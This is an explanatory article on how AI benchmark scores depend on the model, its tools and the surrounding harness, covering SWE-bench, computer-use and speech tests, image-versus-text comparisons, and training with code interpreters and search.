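# Testing AI models whose training included images, code execution and search: what the model can do and what its tools add

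## What a benchmark score measures: model, tools and harness

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress, and they usually report the result as one number for a model. That number also depends on the software around the model, which writes the prompt, runs any outside programs, carries information from one step to the next and ends the attempt. Developers now train models on images and with code interpreters and search engines, so the model itself does some of what the surrounding software once did. This makes it harder to decide what a test of "the model" should exclude.

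A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and repeats. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a very large collection of text, sometimes with images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The weights normally don't change during a test. The model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, including its own output.

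A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or an image cropper. The model writes a tool call, which is output in an agreed format that names the program and supplies its input. Software outside the model recognises the format, runs the program and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, write the exchange as two steps, in which the model emits a call, y_call, and the tool returns y_out = O(y_call), where O is a program that always gives the same output for the same input and does not depend on the model's weights.

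The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that does all this work around the model. The bare model is the trained weights answering from the prompt alone, without tools or outside memory. When a harness runs a model in a loop, so that the result of each action shapes the next, researchers call the combination an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

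### The layers between weights and score

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's dependence on its harness as a_t ~ π_θ(· | c(s_t)). Here s_t is everything on record at step t, π_θ is the model with weights θ, and a_t is the model's output. The function c is the part of the harness that selects and arranges what goes into the context from the record, and the model has no other access to what has happened so far. Two harnesses with different versions of c therefore give the same model different inputs. Zhang and colleagues write the score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H, and object that leaderboards present it as if it depended on M alone.

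Evaluators sometimes claim to have removed the harness. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini models "without any scaffolding or tools" on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks checked by human developers. Their method puts a project's source code into one very long prompt and asks for the repair. The table lists the layers between a model's weights and its score, and shows what that run kept of each.

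| Layer | What it settles | The run "without any scaffolding or tools" |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Which text and images reach the model, and in what form | If a project is too long, a model ranks its files by relevance, and the harness strips comments and tests |
| Prompt template | The instructions around the task | Asks the model to restate the relevant code and then reason in steps |
| Sampling settings | How random the choice of tokens is, and how many attempts there are | Temperature 0.8; eight candidate repairs per task |
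| Tools | Which programs the model can call | None |
| Memory handling | What carries over from one step to the next | None; the repair takes a single call |
| Token budget | How much the model can read and write | A context window of one or two million tokens |
| Stopping rule | When the attempt ends | At the end of the response; the harness then picks one of the eight repairs |
| Grader | What counts as correct | The benchmark's unit tests |

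"No scaffolding" here meant no callable tools and no loop, but the rest of the harness remained. Changes to the prompt took Gemini 1.5 Pro from 9% to 32% before any selection among candidates, and the full method reached 38%. The harness still executed code, running tests on the eight candidates to help choose between them, although the model could not start a test run itself.

The same phrase can describe a quite different setup. SWE-bench's leaderboard for comparing language models is described as having "No tools, no special scaffold structure". Yet each model can use a command-line shell to search files, edit them and run programs, and a loop returns the output to the model. A shell is a tool under the definition above, and a very general one. Even with a harness this small, results from different versions are not necessarily comparable. The older version extracts commands from the model's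 text, while the newer one receives them as formal tool calls.

Even when a bare model answers a multiple-choice question, five of the layers remain: template, sampling, budget, stopping rule and grader. Preprocessing also remains, but only to turn the question into tokens. The research organisation Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 such questions, and found that they used four different prompts and default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely token. When prompts and temperatures were varied, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI could not distinguish that spread from chance on such a short test. Faults in the service that hosts the model can lower scores more. Some hosting companies cut responses off below the length they advertised, which leaves the grader without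 a complete answer to mark.

Grading errors also affect benchmark scores. SWE-bench grades a model's repair with tests the model never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task based on a bug report that a function ignores one of its arguments. To pass, a repair must issue a deprecation warning in exact wording that the report does not contain, so a sensible repair fails and counts against the model.

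### One question in four configurations

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie between 1 and 10,000,000. The answer is 664,579.

The bare model cannot reach the answer by checking the integers one at a time in writing. Lin and Xu illustrate this limit with a loop over ten million integers: the written version grows in proportion to the number of integers, while a Python program for the same job takes a few dozen tokens whatever the range. Even at ten tokens per check, which is a low estimate, the written version would need 100 million tokens, fifty times the two-million-token window that Jiang and colleagues used. If the bare model answers correctly, it most likely recalled the number, since tables of prime counts are common on the web and in textbooks. It might also have worked through one of the counting formulas that mathematicians applied by hand in the nineteenth century,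 though the arithmetic would be very demanding. The answer alone is not enough to tell which it did. It would help to ask for a variant, such as the number of those primes whose digits add up to a multiple of 7. That number is unlikely to be in any available table and no standard formula gives it, so an exact answer from a supposedly bare model would be a reason to look for a leaked answer or a hidden tool.

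With Python, the original question and the variant are about equally easy. A correct answer shows that the model turned the question into a program, wrote the call in the right format and read the result. The interpreter did the counting, so the answer is almost no evidence of the model's arithmetic ability. The program may also contain an error that doesn't affect the answer. For example, `range(1, 10000000)` stops one short of ten million, which is a common mistake, but the count is still right because ten million is not prime.

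Adding a search engine changes the skill being tested again. A correct answer now shows that the model wrote a usable query, recognised a page about the right quantity and copied the figure. Those skills are worth testing if the task is to find facts, but a benchmark meant to measure mathematics would instead measure whether somebody had published the answer, and the variant would probably reveal this.

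A product such as a commercial chat assistant may combine the model, tools and harness with a system prompt written by the company, memory of earlier conversations and a router that sends different questions to different models. A correct answer shows that the product can answer such questions, which may be all a customer needs to know. Testers cannot credit the answer to any one part without a record of what the product did.

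### SWE-bench, from pasted files to agents

The distinction between testing a model and testing a system has shifted within a single benchmark. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 issues, typically bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects, each with the change that resolved it. The model receives an issue and must write a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the project's tests, at least one of which failed before the human fix and passed after it.

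The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, far too much for the context windows of 2023. Jimenez and colleagues therefore chose some files with BM25, a standard method for ranking documents by matching words, then pasted them into a prompt and asked the model for a patch. The model could not open other files or run anything. Claude 2, the best model tested, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

That test used bare models, but part of the harness, BM25 retrieval, selected the text they read. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, BM25 retrieved none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues instead supplied the files that the human repair had changed, which they call "oracle" retrieval, Claude 2's score rose to 4.8%. It reached 5.9% when they also hid most of the code that the repair had left unchanged. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the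 gains came from the selection of text.

In May 2024, seven months after the first paper, many of the same researchers published *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which gave the model a computer and a set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, and the editor rejects changes that introduce certain errors. The harness shortens all but the last five command outputs to a single line each, and it submits whatever edits exist once a run has cost more than four dollars. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of the issues from pasted files and 12.47% in this harness. On a 300-task subset, it resolved 2.67% with pasted files, 11% with an ordinary Linux shell and 18% with the purpose-built commands, so a little over half of the gain came with the shell.

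From then on, the leading entries were agents, and developers described them that way. Anthropic reported a score of 49% on SWE-bench Verified for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and wrote that the benchmark evaluates "an entire 'agent' system" and not the model in isolation. Its harness had just two tools, a shell and a file editor, and ran until the model finished or exceeded its context window. The model could interpret images, but the harness could not open image files, so this ability could not affect the score, and some tasks in a plotting library were especially hard.

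The SWE-bench team, which said it had been "initially interested in evaluating LMs primarily", then set up the shell-only leaderboard described above to return to that purpose. The team reported that its minimal harness, about 100 lines of Python, reached 65% on the Verified set in July 2025. Results have since approached the ceiling. In a table from the evaluation company Vals AI, which has archived the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 98% of the tasks that a developer could finish within 15 minutes and 97% of those that take up to an hour.

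Harnesses became simpler while scores rose, as one would expect if models had learned skills that special commands once supplied. But the models also improved in many other ways over the same years, and the harness still affected scores. According to Epoch AI's page for its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation, overhauling the harness, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly.

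### When the tool was there during training

Developers can train a model in the same kind of harness that will later be used to test it. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes a simple method of running a model on repair tasks in a particular harness, keeping the successful runs and training the model on them. A tool available during such training is a trained-in tool, because the training has adjusted the weights for using it. Evaluators can still switch it off. The trained model's score without any tools is its tool-free accuracy, and the tool gap is its accuracy with tools minus its tool-free accuracy on the same questions.

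In the first SWE-bench paper, Jimenez and colleagues trained a model, SWE-Llama 13b, on prompts that held exactly the files to be edited. It resolved 91 issues when tested on such prompts, not far behind Claude 2's 110. On prompts filled by BM25, it resolved 0.70%, against 1.96% for Claude 2. Missing files lowered both models' scores, but SWE-Llama kept less than a fifth of its score while Claude 2 kept about two-fifths. Jimenez and colleagues suspect this is because SWE-Llama had learned to edit every file in the prompt, and BM25 supplied many that needed no change. They did not isolate that cause, and the two models differ in other respects. If they are right, the 0.70% accurately reflects how SWE-Llama performed on unfamiliar prompts but is a poor estimate of how well it could repair code.

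Accuracy without a tool is also hard to interpret when the model was trained with that tool. One view is that the test isolates the model's own ability, since whatever it still gets right must come from the weights. Another is that training taught the model to hand certain steps to the tool, so removing the tool puts the model in a condition it was not prepared for, and it may fail at steps it could have learned to do in writing. Low accuracy without the tool is consistent with both views.

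## Training on images and text together, and the tests it makes possible

Before models accepted images or sound, the harness had to convert every picture, screen and recording into text. A character-recognition program read the words in a scan, a speech recogniser transcribed a call, and the operating system listed the buttons in a window. Scores depended partly on these converters. A model trained on images or audio can take that input directly, so evaluators can remove the converter and test more of what the model itself does. But a test that contains images doesn't necessarily measure vision, and researchers have devised several ways to check whether it does.

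### From pixels to tokens

A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. For text, the software looks up the vector in a table whose values come from training. Turning an image into vectors takes more steps. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) use much the same procedure, at different sizes. Both study native multimodal models, which learn from text and images from the start of training.

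The software first resizes the image to fit a token limit. Wu and colleagues allow at most 1,536 tokens per image in their tests, with one token for each patch of 32 by 32 pixels. A full-screen capture of 1920 by 1080 pixels would need about 2,040 patches, so the software shrinks it to roughly 1,650 by 930. When the prompt also contains worked examples, the limit drops to 512 tokens. The capture then shrinks to half its original width and height, so letters 12 pixels high become 6 pixels high.

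Next, the software cuts the image into its grid of patches. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A single layer of weights converts those numbers into one vector as long as a text token's vector. This step is called embedding, and training adjusts its weights along with all the others. Finally, the software places the patch vectors where the image belongs in the text, and the model processes the whole sequence. In the models that Shukor and colleagues trained, a text token can draw only on what comes before it, while each patch can draw on all the other patches in its image, including later ones.

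The harness resizes images during preprocessing, before the model sees them, and this can affect scores. Shukor and colleagues trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which give 256 patches of 14 by 14. Ordinary text in a screenshot would be unreadable at that size. Wu and colleagues found that worked examples improved results on spatial questions, while text-reading and recognition scores stayed flat or fell. They suggest that examples help a model more with spatial relations than with fine detail. But adding examples also cut the image budget by two-thirds, and that cut alone could lower reading scores.

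### Early and late fusion

Many models that accept images have a separate vision encoder, a network that processes the patches before the language model receives them. The developer usually takes an encoder already trained on pictures and a language model already trained on text, joins them with a small connecting layer, and continues training on mixed data. This approach is called late fusion. In early fusion, the patch vectors go straight into the main network without an encoder, and the developer trains that network from scratch on all the data.

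Those descriptions combine a choice of architecture with a choice of training history, and the two can come apart. Shukor and colleagues define a native model by its history alone, so a model with a vision encoder still counts if its developer trained every part together from scratch. This let them compare the architectures fairly. They trained 457 models, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters (the weights in use for any one token), and measured each model's loss on data held out from training. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. They fitted the results to

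L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Computing cost, C, is roughly 6ND for early fusion.

The two architectures performed about equally. In both, the lowest achievable loss fell in proportion to C^−0.049, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute reduced it by about 11%. Early fusion did slightly better among small models, and it trained faster and used less memory. With a hundred times the compute, the best early-fusion model would be about 11 times larger and the best late-fusion model about 19 times larger.

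This result does not show that early fusion beats the usual practice of joining parts that have already been trained. Shukor and colleagues compared a model trained from scratch with one that started from a language model already trained on more than two trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch needed fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens to catch up on image captions, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with images.

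They also tested mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router selects which of them process each token. With eight experts per layer, these models reached a lower loss than ordinary models with the same number of active parameters, though the advantage shrank as models grew. Some experts came to handle mostly image patches and others mostly text, especially in the first and last layers. Letting the router choose the experts worked better than assigning separate ones to images and text in advance.

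Shukor and colleagues fitted their main scaling laws to a loss averaged over captions, mixed documents and plain text, which can hide an improvement on one kind of data that makes the model worse on another. Wu and colleagues therefore fitted separate laws for the language and multimodal objectives, using mixture-of-experts models with up to 3 billion active parameters. For text, the best model size grew with training compute C at about C^0.65 in every data mixture. For multimodal data, the exponent fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as the ratio of multimodal to text tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.3, a modest shift towards using extra compute for more data instead of a larger model.

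Adding images made text learning less efficient. With 0.3 multimodal tokens for every text token, a model needed about 17% more total computing to match the text loss of a text-only model. Training the same model on the same text plus the multimodal tokens takes 30% more computing, so by this estimate the images replaced some of the text training. The 17% figure comes from fitted curves, so a model of any particular size may not match the text-only loss with that much extra computing.

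The two studies disagree on how to split training compute (C) between model size and data. For mixture-of-experts models, Shukor and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.36 and the amount of data as C^0.66, almost the reverse of the split that Wu and colleagues report. The studies used different data, losses and ways of counting compute, so neither study's exponents can safely be applied to another developer's model.

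### What loss leaves out

Loss is a good way to compare designs trained on the same data, but it is a weaker guide to benchmark ability because it averages over every predicted token. In a caption for a chart, the digit that gives the value counts no more than the word "the", and a model can predict much of a caption from the words alone. Shukor and colleagues checked their ranking by fine-tuning three 1.5-billion-parameter models and testing them on five sets of questions about images. Late fusion averaged 46.8%, early fusion 47.6% and mixture-of-experts 48.2%, the same ranking as by loss. But late fusion was marginally ahead of early fusion on two of the five sets, and Shukor and colleagues list the link between loss and benchmark results as an open question. Wu and colleagues had no multimodal validation measure they considered solid, so they relied on smoothed training loss.

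Their benchmark results show that text-only tests can reflect what a model learned from images, an effect that average loss would have missed. With the amount of text held equal, average accuracy across 16 text benchmarks was about the same with and without image training. But the models trained with images did better on text-only questions about mazes and maps, and their lead widened with model size. These models had also seen up to 75 billion more tokens in total, but if extra training helped in general, it should have raised the other text scores too.

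Product announcements use "native" loosely. Moonshot AI presented its Kimi K2.5 as a native multimodal model, while Wu and colleagues cite it as an example of late fusion. In an announcement, the word may mean only that a single product accepts images without an outside converter. That affects what a harness has to do, but readers can infer little from it about how the developer trained the model.

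### Operating a computer from the screen

In computer-use tests, a model operates a desktop with mouse and keyboard actions. The operating system can supply an accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements meant for software that reads the screen aloud to blind users. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop, compared this list with screenshots as input. The full list could run to millions of tokens, so the harness dropped some elements and kept only the type, name, text, position and size of the rest. A model given the list could copy a button's coordinates, while a model given only a screenshot had to find the button and estimate them.

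| Model | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (text) and GPT-4V (images) | 12.24% | 5.26% | 12.17% |
| GPT-4o | 11.36% | 5.03% | 11.21% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 4.81% | 5.40% | 5.10% |

GPT-4o was tested with both kinds of input, and it scored more than twice as high with the list as with the screenshot. Giving it both together did not raise its score further. Gemini Pro 1.5, however, did slightly better with screenshots than with the list. People unfamiliar with the software completed about 72% of the tasks.

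Screenshots have since become a standard input, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers report scores above that human figure on a revised version of the benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives every model screenshots and sets 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them, while the leading agents score 79–83% on the original tasks.

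A model that receives screenshots can still do much of its work without relying on them. For example, an agent that edits a spreadsheet with a script doesn't have to find a cell on the screen. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget on code, programming interfaces and file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 split its budget about evenly between such methods and the graphical interface, at roughly 37% each. Vision may therefore have played only a small part in a task that an agent completed.

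ScreenSpot-Pro gives the model a high-resolution screenshot of professional software and a description of an element, and the model must locate that element. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports scores without tools, so the models could not use code to crop or zoom in on the screenshot. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they use each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort. Still, locating the right element depends heavily on seeing it, so these scores are stronger evidence of vision than a completed desktop task. The test doesn't measure whether the model would know which element to click next.

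Structured text is still useful. *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of business software, found that models scored lowest with screenshots alone, higher overall with the accessibility tree, and highest with both. *Tactile* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent accessibility information, with text recognition as a fallback, and the agent's success rate on a set of Mac tasks rose from 41% to 50%. The gain was about 10 points in applications with well-described interface elements and under 6 points in the others.

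Such descriptions are often incomplete, particularly in older software, and some platforms lack them. *OS-Omni* (2026) uses screenshots as its main setting because they are available everywhere and give every agent the same kind of input. Screenshot-only scores are therefore easier to compare across platforms, but they may understate what the model can do in a product that also reads the tree.

### Hearing speech directly

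A voice assistant can work as a cascade, in which one program transcribes the caller's words, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and another program speaks it. *EVA-Bench* (2026) contrasts this with speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce audio, and with hybrids, which take in audio but use a separate program to speak. The transcript leaves out tone of voice and may contain errors, so a model that receives the audio has more information, though it may not use it.

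Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, writes the possible advantage as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the right answer. I(A; Y) is the mutual information between audio and answer, the amount by which hearing the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer. If ΔI is close to zero, the transcript contains nearly everything needed, and a speech model should behave like a cascade. To test this, Billa paired the Whisper transcriber with the same language model that each open speech model was built on. Otherwise, a difference in reasoning could look like a difference in hearing.

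On news classification, the speech model Ultravox and its matching cascade agreed almost completely, with a kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, and the transcription was correct in 81% of those shared errors. On this task, Ultravox was in effect a transcriber followed by a language model. This does not hold for every design, since another speech model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed less with its matching cascade, with a kappa of 0.54 on judging whether a film review was positive.

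None of the speech models beat the strongest cascade at recognising emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, although hearing the audio directly should help with this task. The three open models did worse than the cascade, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash equalled it, at about 52%. Gemini led on sarcasm, with 68% against 60%, but Billa could not match Gemini's language model in the cascade, so better reasoning may account for some of that lead. On the film reviews, Gemini was 2 points ahead of the cascade in quiet conditions but almost 6 points behind in the loudest background chatter.

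Newer models do only slightly worse with clear speech than with text. *From Text to Voice* (2026) gave models the same requests as text and as synthesised speech, and measured whether they called the right tools. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 73.0% with text and 70.4% with speech, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 64.0% and 59.2%. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 and 3 Flash did about as well from audio as cascades, but that a perfect transcript gave better results than either.

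Small mishearings matter more when a task requires exact details. *SpeechGym* (2026) trained and tested voice agents entirely in speech and found that most failures came from misheard values, which led to failed tool calls and repeated attempts. This seems to conflict with Billa's finding that shared errors mostly followed correct transcription. The tasks probably explain the difference, because a news story is still recognisable after one wrong word, but a booking fails if the agent mishears one digit.

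Evaluators who want to test only the language model can leave out the sound. *MTVA-Bench* (2026) supplies text with the kinds of errors and broken sentences that a transcriber produces, so that a model isn't penalised for a recogniser it doesn't control. This measures how well the model handles imperfect transcripts, which an ordinary text benchmark would miss, but not how well it understands audio. To test that, *ESCUCHA* (2026), a Spanish benchmark, compares audio models with a cascade and with text-only models. Only questions on which the audio models do better than both are good evidence that they use information in the sound beyond the words.

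A single model can also work as a cascade. In *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), the model Audex scored 90 on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, by transcribing each question itself and then reasoning over the transcript.

### Playing a game by sight

A game harness can give a model screenshots, text describing the game's state, or both. When Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* in 2025, its harness supplied screenshots along with text information read from the game's memory, so the run didn't show that the model could find its way by sight. In vision-only play, the model receives only frames, returns button presses, and has to infer walls, objects and its own position from the images. DeepMind's 2015 Atari system learned from only the pixels and the score, although DeepMind trained it separately for each game.

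Playing a game from images alone tests several abilities at once. If a character gets stuck in a corner, the model may have misread a wall, forgotten where it had been, planned badly or, in a game that doesn't pause, reacted too late. A second run with the same positions supplied as text would help separate misreading from the other causes. A game score earned from text, as when a harness supplies the frames of ARC-AGI-3 as grids of numbers, doesn't measure how well the model reads images.

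### The same task as text and as an image

A more direct check is to give a model the same task in two forms. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and replaced some of the words with pictures. A question about playing cards might show a picture of cards instead of the word. The 1,516 questions contain 6,946 such pictures. All 42 models tested did worse with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points and 19.6 on average. The average drop was 10.1 points for models trained to reason at length and 25.5 for the others.

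Pictures make the input longer, which might have lowered accuracy. To check, Hua and colleagues restored the words and added blank white images of the same size, and accuracy changed by no more than one point. When they replaced each word with an image of the printed word, accuracy fell much less than with pictures. Most of the drop seems to come from difficulty recognising what a picture is meant to show.

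Unclear pictures may explain some of the gap between the text and picture versions. Two people who picked each picture's intended concept from four options were right 92% and 89% of the time, and a typical question has four to five pictures, so many questions probably include one that a person could misread. Hua and colleagues also kept only questions that another model had answered correctly as text, which may favour the text version for similar models. The gap is large enough that vision very likely accounts for much of it, but its exact size depends on how they made the test.

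Printed text gives a tighter comparison because the words stay identical. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as ordinary text and as an image of the text. In another condition, the model first transcribed the image, then answered from its transcript in a fresh prompt. The table shows three of their results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

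| Model | Text | Image of the text | Image transcribed, then answered as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56% | 30.71% | 94.77% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01% | 42.53% | 87.87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83% | 96.51% | 68.16% |

Qwen3-VL-8B's low score on problems given as images mostly measured how it responded to prompts in that form. The model could read the problems well enough to get almost 95% right from its own transcripts of them. Sun and colleagues found that image input led models to skip the working and write answers 5 to 19 times shorter. When they trained models to produce the same working for images as for text, the gap between image and text scores closed.

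Restoring the step that transcribes images into text helped the two smaller models in the table but lowered GPT-5.2's score by 28 points. An evaluator who keeps an old transcription step for consistency could therefore underestimate a newer model's ability. Other details of the harness also mattered. Pixtral-12B solved under 4% of the problems as plain text but 55% after transcribing them from images. The prompt or the form of its answers is a more likely cause of this gap than its ability to read images or do arithmetic.

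Changing only the font also moved accuracy by as much as 47 points, and handwriting-style letters gave the worst results. On questions about scientific papers, almost every model did better with images of the real pages than with extracted text. GPT-5.2 scored 77% with the images and 52% with the text. Sun and colleagues think this is because training data contains many real documents. A gap measured on plain black text over a white background may be a poor guide to how a model reads an actual invoice.

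A small gap between text and image scores doesn't prove that a model sees well either. *TwinICL* (2026) tested six models on equivalent text and image tasks, each with 16 worked examples. On average, the models scored 20 points higher on the text versions. On some tasks about whether neighbouring items were the same, the gap was small because the models scored close to chance on both versions.

### Asking about an image that isn't there

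The simplest way to check whether a question needs its image is to leave the image out. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with four leading models on six image and video benchmarks, without telling the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They often described details of the missing image in their reasoning, so a convincing description does not prove that a model used an image.

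When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they left the image out without saying so. Benchmark designers have used that kind of explicit guessing to find questions that don't need a picture, so they may have missed many. For example, MMMU-Pro's designers removed questions that text-only models could solve, but three models still answered 45–50% of the benchmark correctly without images.

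Part of this success comes from patterns in the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model saw no X-rays, so a high score on ReXVQA doesn't by itself show that a model can read them.

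The 70–80% figure is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, and it needs some correction because random guessing contributes to both. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, half of which a model would get right by guessing. A model that scored 75% with images would therefore keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing without them. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%, which is still high for a test of vision.

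Asadi and colleagues also claim that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, on every benchmark. Their own counts don't always support this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions without images, or 32%, and 68.8% with them, so the images added about 37 points. The counts may come from a different run, but they show how much the result varies between models.

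Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy, B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. On MicroVQA this left 240 questions, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The low score is partly a product of the filter. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about half of the questions, so the filter also discards many questions that do need the image. Every model guessed wrong on the questions that remain, which can push a score below the 20% expected from chance. They accept that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

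Withholding an image shows what a model can answer without it, but the model may still use the image when it is present, even on a question it could have guessed. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that researchers can't tell from the output alone whether an answer given with the image relied on it, so they have to infer this by comparing answers with and without the image. A stricter check would swap the image for a similar one that changes the right answer. A model that was ignoring the image should give the same answer after the swap.

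## Training with a code interpreter and a search engine

A model trained on images can do work that once required a converter. Training with a code interpreter or a search engine instead teaches the model to use the tool better, while the tool still does the calculating or searching. Developers mostly do this with reinforcement learning, letting the model use the tool while it attempts its tasks.

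### One training episode

The earlier question about primes below ten million whose digits add up to a multiple of 7 could be a training task. The harness puts the question into a prompt that explains how to call Python, and the episode then runs as follows.

1. The model writes some reasoning, for instance that it could list the primes and add up the digits of each.
2. It writes a program between the markers that the prompt specified.
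3. The harness stops generation at the closing marker, so the model cannot go on to write a result of its own.
4. The interpreter runs the program, and the harness adds whatever it prints to the context, whether a number or an error message.
5. The model continues from there. It may correct the program, make another call or answer.
6. A grader compares the final answer with the stored one and assigns a reward.

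Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, write one round of this loop as

c_t = f_θ(q, h_t),  r_t = I(c_t),  h_{t+1} = h_t ∪ c_t ∪ r_t

where q is the question, h_t is everything in the record so far, f_θ is the model, c_t is the program it writes, I is the interpreter and r_t is the result. They give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRT*, add a penalty if every program in an attempt fails to run. Neither scheme marks the individual steps.

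*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for turning these rewards into changes to the weights by comparing several attempts at the same question. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the question has no effect.

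Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless tool call in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the call that produced the answer. Over many attempts, training reinforces useful calls more only because they appear more often in the successful ones.

### Why training ignores the tool's own words

The record of an episode contains text from the tool as well as from the model. Trainers use a mask to leave the tool's text out of the loss. In the stage of learning from examples that often precedes reinforcement learning, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues write the loss as

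L = −(1/Σ_j δ_j) Σ_j δ_j log P(X_j | X_<j)

where X_j is the token at position j and X_<j is everything before it. The mask, δ_j, is 1 if the token belongs to the model's own reasoning, code or answer and 0 if it came from the tool. Tool output drops out of the sum, but it remains in X_<j, where it still influences the model's later tokens. The model therefore learns to use the output without learning to predict it.

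Without the mask, rewarding a correct answer would also make the model more likely to produce the words of the retrieved page, as if it had chosen them. The model would then learn to write search results, which the search engine already supplies. *R-Search* (2025), which masks retrieved text, describes the damage as noise in the training signal and a mismatch with the intended objective. Li and colleagues report that masking the interpreter's output made training much less likely to collapse.

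In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the mask's effect on training with search. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, once with the mask and once without. The average share of exactly correct answers across seven question sets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, and the model trained with the mask did better on every set. The test covers only one model and one training algorithm, but the difference is large.

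Retrieved facts can still affect the weights. If the model copies a date from a page into its reasoning or answer, those tokens count as the model's own output, and training makes them more or less likely. *R-Search* uses this deliberately by having the model write out evidence from the search results and including that passage in training, so that the model learns to select and combine what it finds.

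### What the model learns to do

A model that has a tool may not call it at the right times. Li and colleagues gave Python to models that had learned to reason mainly in text. On 100 test problems, they wrote code about half the time. The figure rose to 90% when the harness began their reasoning with a sentence proposing several Python calls. Even then, the models often worked through a long calculation in text before writing the program, or repeated it in text after the program had finished.

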